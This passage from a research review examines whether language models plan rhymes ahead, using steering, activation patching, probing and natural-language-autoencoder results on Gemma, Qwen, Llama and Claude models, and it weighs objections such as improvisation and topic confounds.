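Model size may explain the negative results. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Haiku, but Jacopin assumes it is hundreds of times larger than his models. Hanna and Ameisen found that short-range planning improved with scale, and in *Where's the Plan?* only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 relied on the line break for its rhyme. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B planned in some of the coding tasks, and Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in models with as few as one billion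 parameters. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with the tasks where planning most reduces their training error. If so, a small model might plan when it writes code but not when it writes poems.

Another possibility is that the plans exist but the learned features don't capture them. This is a serious concern for Jacopin's steering experiments and a lesser one for the other two studies. Even Haiku's far larger CLT may not have captured every planned word. The patching test makes this explanation much less likely for Gemma 2 2B, at least for a plan stored at the line break. It doesn't make it less likely for Qwen3, where the transcoders could have failed to capture a plan for a particular word.

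The models may also improvise. Jacopin stated this as a finding in an earlier draft, then withdrew it after reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove there is none. He now says only that he did not find one. There is also evidence for improvisation beyond his failed searches. Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism that produces rhymes without planning the line, and rhyming collapsed when they disabled parts of it. In Gemma, Nainani and colleagues found sound and theme features meeting at the last word.

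Improvisation is also compatible with the explanation based on size, since a model may improvise because it is too small to have learned anything better. For the couplets tested here, that is probably the best explanation for Gemma 2 2B and for most of what Qwen3 does up to 14 billion parameters. Improvisation in these models is weak evidence against the Haiku result, which came from a far more capable model. The Haiku result also included the step that Jacopin could not reproduce, suppressing planned-word features that the model had activated itself.

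## Tests that steer, patch or decode activations directly

Most of the results on open models so far relied on learned features, so they depended on whether those features had captured the plan. Other researchers don't use learned features and instead change a model's activations directly, by steering or activation patching, or translate the activations into words.

Steering and patching take so little compute that researchers can use them on many models. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for one modestly sized model takes days on an expensive GPU. They made their steering vectors from 85 example lines per rhyme family, and the most capable models often needed only a few. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford University patched models of up to 70 billion parameters, five times the size of the largest model that Hanna and Ameisen traced.

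Patching also rules out missing features as the reason for a negative result, as in Jacopin's test on Gemma 2 2B. But patching changes everything in the activation at once, so a positive result doesn't show whether the model had stored a word, a sound or a topic.

### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing". The researchers kept 20 lines per family for testing and used the rest to compute steering vectors. The vector from family A to family B is

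$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the model's average activations over the lines in each family, at one layer and one token position. Adding the plain difference would move an average "A" activation to where the average "B" activation lies. The researchers found that overshooting a little, with a multiplier of 1.5, worked more consistently. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and for each model they used the layer and position with the largest effect.

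In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model. The new rhyme usually appeared about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. It appeared much less often in only two models, both among the weakest at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering on the last word.

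Even in those two models, the newline seems to encode a rhyme sound more than a particular word. The researchers tried to steer one couplet towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that models may begin to plan for specific words as they get larger, which would fit the Haiku result, though one couplet is weak evidence.

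Jacopin objects that a fixed multiplier doesn't steer every model equally strongly. When he repeated the method on three models, the length of the vector ranged from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, and steering made Gemma rhyme more often instead of less. Some of the variation in length is expected, since the vector reflects the scale of each model's activations. He also steered at a fixed depth, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer. But his results are a good reason not to conclude much from differences in steering success between models.

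### The look-back objection

Steering on the last word of the first line has the same weakness as Hanna and Ameisen's changes to the sound features there, because it would also work on a model that improvises. Such a model looks back for its rhyme only near the end of the second line, and would then find "-ight" instead of the sound of "wing" and write "light". So the only intervention that succeeded in all 23 models can't show that any of them planned.

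Steering at the newline is better evidence, but the objection still partly applies. A model could copy the rhyme sound to the newline and use it only at the end of the next line. It would then have stored the sound early without choosing a word or preparing for one.

Evidence that the rhyme affects the words before it would count against improvisation. Maar and colleagues look for this with a regeneration test. They take the steered line, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and remove its last word. They also remove the first line, so that nothing indicates a rhyme. The model then completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" without steering. If it tends to choose "light" or another "-ight" word, the earlier words must lead there by themselves.

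Some rhyme families are common endings anyway, so the researchers estimated chance from how often the model produced words from the other families. All the models beat chance on their unsteered lines. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

This is a real reply to the objection. A model that ignored the rhyme until the last word would have no reason to write a line that leads to it. But there are at least two other ways to get the same result:

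- **Topic:** Lines that end in "night" and "light" may tend to be about darkness and the sky. The averaged vector could carry that topic into the new line, and the topic would then favour "light". The researchers rebalanced families in which one word dominated, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.
- **Stopping:** A model could keep the rhyme sound ready and finish the line as soon as a rhyming word happens to fit. The words before it would then lead to the rhyme because of where the line stopped, even if the model had not chosen them for that purpose.

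Maar and colleagues have other evidence that the rhyme changes earlier words. They gave Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and its reply began "And stood for years, enduring" and ended "every trick". When they steered it towards "-ain" at the newline, "sun and rain" became the more likely ending. "Every" and "sun" both come before the rhyme word, and "sun" makes little sense unless something like "rain" is coming.

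The researchers traced much of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations to two attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Both heads read from the last word of the first line and from the newline. When the researchers gave these heads their outputs from a steered run in an otherwise unsteered model, they recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect. The test covered only four couplets, at points where steering was known to matter.

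The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of words only late in the second line. This is evidence of backward planning over the last few words, as in "sun and rain", but not that Gemma builds the whole line around its ending.

A small experiment outside poetry tests the improvisation explanation more directly. Gemma 3 27B had to answer questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, starting from "Now there". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" for this question in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. Steering must have affected the number other than through the verb, at least for this question, because the model never wrote "1" when the researchers simply added "is" to the prompt. Across the test questions, though, steering changed only 9% of answers from "3" to "1".

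### Why two studies disagree about backward planning

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen found little of it when Qwen3 wrote couplets. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since both studies included Qwen3.

The regeneration test omits the first line and uses no steering, so any preference for the right rhyme must come from the remaining words. It compares that preference with chance, and with enough samples it will detect even a weak effect.

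Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the steering in place. These pushed the models toward a rhyme whichever version of the second line they completed, so the earlier words in that line could make a difference only by adding to this effect.

The bird's wing couplet shows how the two tests could give different results. On its own, "bathed in a golden" leads easily to "light", but "where true joy will" doesn't lead to any particular "-ight" word. A model that already favors an "-ight" rhyme could still finish the second fragment with "ignite". The regeneration test would detect this difference between the fragments, while Hanna and Ameisen's test might miss it.

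Hanna and Ameisen also steered differently, changing only the sound features found by their search, which missed many. An averaged vector changes everything that distinguishes the two sets of lines, which may include more of the plan but also the topic. Running the regeneration test on lines steered through sound features alone would help separate these explanations.

The two results are compatible if the rhyme has a modest influence on the words shortly before it. That would be more than pure improvisation, but less than Maar and colleagues' description of planning as a "universal mechanism" might suggest. A model could beat chance on the regeneration test without having chosen its ending before it began the line.

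### A line break that matters in one model

Ma and Rui asked where the rhyme information is and whether the model uses it there. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from a single activation. In the largest model of each family they tested (Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B), a probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet result was not just a general ability to predict later words.

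They then patched activations between pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the other first line when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
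| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect at the newline peaked at 63%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, which is wide because they used only five pairs of lines. Patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. Steering vectors showed the same switch, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the newline.

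Information about the rhyme reaches the newline through a few attention heads. Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the last word, recorded what selected heads then wrote to the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. Inserting the outputs of five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the peak effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B instead carry the rhyme from the newline into the second line.

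Patching shows that changing the activation at the newline can change the rhyme, but not that the model needs the newline. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma uses rhyme information there without intervention. Maar and colleagues partly answer this by blocking attention in Gemma 3 27B. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to only the newline or only the last word, but failed when they blocked both. The regeneration score was highest with neither blocked, which suggests that the model normally uses both positions but can rhyme using only one.

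Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B use it, but the much larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Since both positive cases are Gemma models, something about their design or training may matter. Gemma gives a comma and a line break separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them. That difference alone can't explain the results, because Gemma 3 12B also separates them and showed no effect.

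### Reading the plan as text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers returned to the carrot couplet with a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that they built from copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

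$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ is the description, and $R$ turns the description back into an activation. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers encouraged readable text by first training both models on summaries written by Claude.

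They applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, a later Claude model, at the newline after "grab it". The resulting description mentioned an animal in a humorous verse and gave possible continuations such as "He was a hungry rabbit". It also contained "habit", the other candidate rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

To test whether this plan affected the output, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference only at the newline. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With strong enough steering, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

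Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Even when "rabbit" disappeared, fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole newline activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it.

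The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This is a useful check on the original finding because it doesn't depend on the CLT or its features.

The descriptions themselves may be unreliable. The one for this couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, cites this as an invented detail and recommends looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the model writing the description could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. This is a particular concern here because a copy of Opus that recovered only "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation could easily infer "rabbit".

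The steering experiment only partly solves this problem. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general, because the edited text contained that word. The example is also stronger evidence for forward planning than for backward planning, because the words "His hunger was like a" stayed the same and would suit almost any animal.

The Opus 4.6 test used a second Claude model and a second method, the autoencoder, but it came from the same laboratory and used the same couplet. Reusing the couplet is also a problem because Opus's normal second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", was word for word what Haiku had written. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so Opus may have been recalling it from training, a possibility that a new couplet would have ruled out.
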